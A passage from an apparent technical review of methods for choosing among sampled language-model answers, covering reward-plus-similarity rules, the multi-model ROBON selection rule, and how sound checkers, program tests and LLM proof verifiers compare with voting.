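With $\beta=0$ this is best-of-N, and with a very large $\beta$ only similarity counts. If similarity is 1 for equal answers and 0 otherwise, the second term is $\beta$ times the answer's share of the samples. In the earlier example with ten samples, the rule picks the stray answer 17 when $\beta$ is below about 0.23, the correct answer 42 from there up to $\beta=4$, and the most common answer 36 beyond that. Unlike a weighted vote, the rule uses only the candidate's own score, so low-scoring samples add as much support as high-scoring ones.

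They tested the rule on open-ended requests to an assistant, with up to 128 responses each, and it beat both best-of-N and similarity alone in a wide range of settings. A second reward model graded the chosen responses, so the improvement was measured by that model's scores and not directly by people's judgments. The scores used to choose a response were rather poor; their rank correlations with the grader's scores were 0.32 to 0.40. Similarity to the other responses probably helps most when scores are this weak.

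### Reward and agreement across several models

A rule from December 2025 uses agreement to decide which samples to consider at all. Geuter and Kornhardt (2025), in *ROBON*, draw from four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and build up a set of samples one at a time. Each model has one candidate waiting. The rule adds whichever candidate gives the set the highest score, and only that model then generates another. With the settings they used, the score of a set is very nearly

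$$0.4\,r+0.6\,g,$$

where $r$ is the highest reward in the set and $g$ is the share of the set that agrees with that sample's answer. At the end, the rule returns the sample in the set with the highest reward.

Suppose the set has ten samples, the best one has a reward of 0.95, and eight of the ten share its answer. Adding a sample with a reward of 0.99 and a new answer would give a score of 0.45. Adding a lower-reward sample that agrees with the eight would give 0.87, so the 0.99 sample stays out. The protection is incomplete because the first sample to join is the one with the highest reward. If that sample is a false positive, it wins unless one with an even higher reward joins later.

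With 256 samples per problem, this rule averaged 58.1% over five benchmarks, while best-of-N with each single model averaged between 56.2% and 56.4%. Best-of-N with the samples split equally among the models averaged 56.0%, so mixing models alone did not raise the score. The gain is uncertain because each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points. With 16 samples per problem, there was no gain. The rule was not compared with a weighted vote.

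The rule still needs answers to match exactly, ignoring spaces and capitalization. Geuter and Kornhardt suggest using embedding similarity for open-ended tasks, which would add that measure's errors.

### When a checker makes voting unnecessary

None of these substitutes is needed if a sound checker, one that never accepts a wrong sample, is available. The clearest example is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. One accepted proof is enough, even if every other sample failed and none resembles it, so accuracy equals coverage. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask.

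Tests for programs are usually less reliable than this. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) treat the full set of LiveCodeBench tests as a perfect checker and compare it with weaker ones, including artificial checkers that reject 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. If 10% of programs are correct, and a checker accepts all of those but rejects only 75% of the wrong ones, about 31% of the accepted programs are correct. Agreement among the accepted programs can still help choose a correct one.

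A verifier that certifies answers can also certify wrong ones. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a language model checked proof steps and either certified an answer or declined to. Over three runs on the same problems, 92 of its 105 certified answers (88%) were correct, compared with 29 of 35 (83%) for a majority vote. The verifier wrote about 45,000 tokens per problem, more than eight times as many as the generator needed for one sample. Since 13 certified answers were wrong, it would still make sense to check whether other samples agree.
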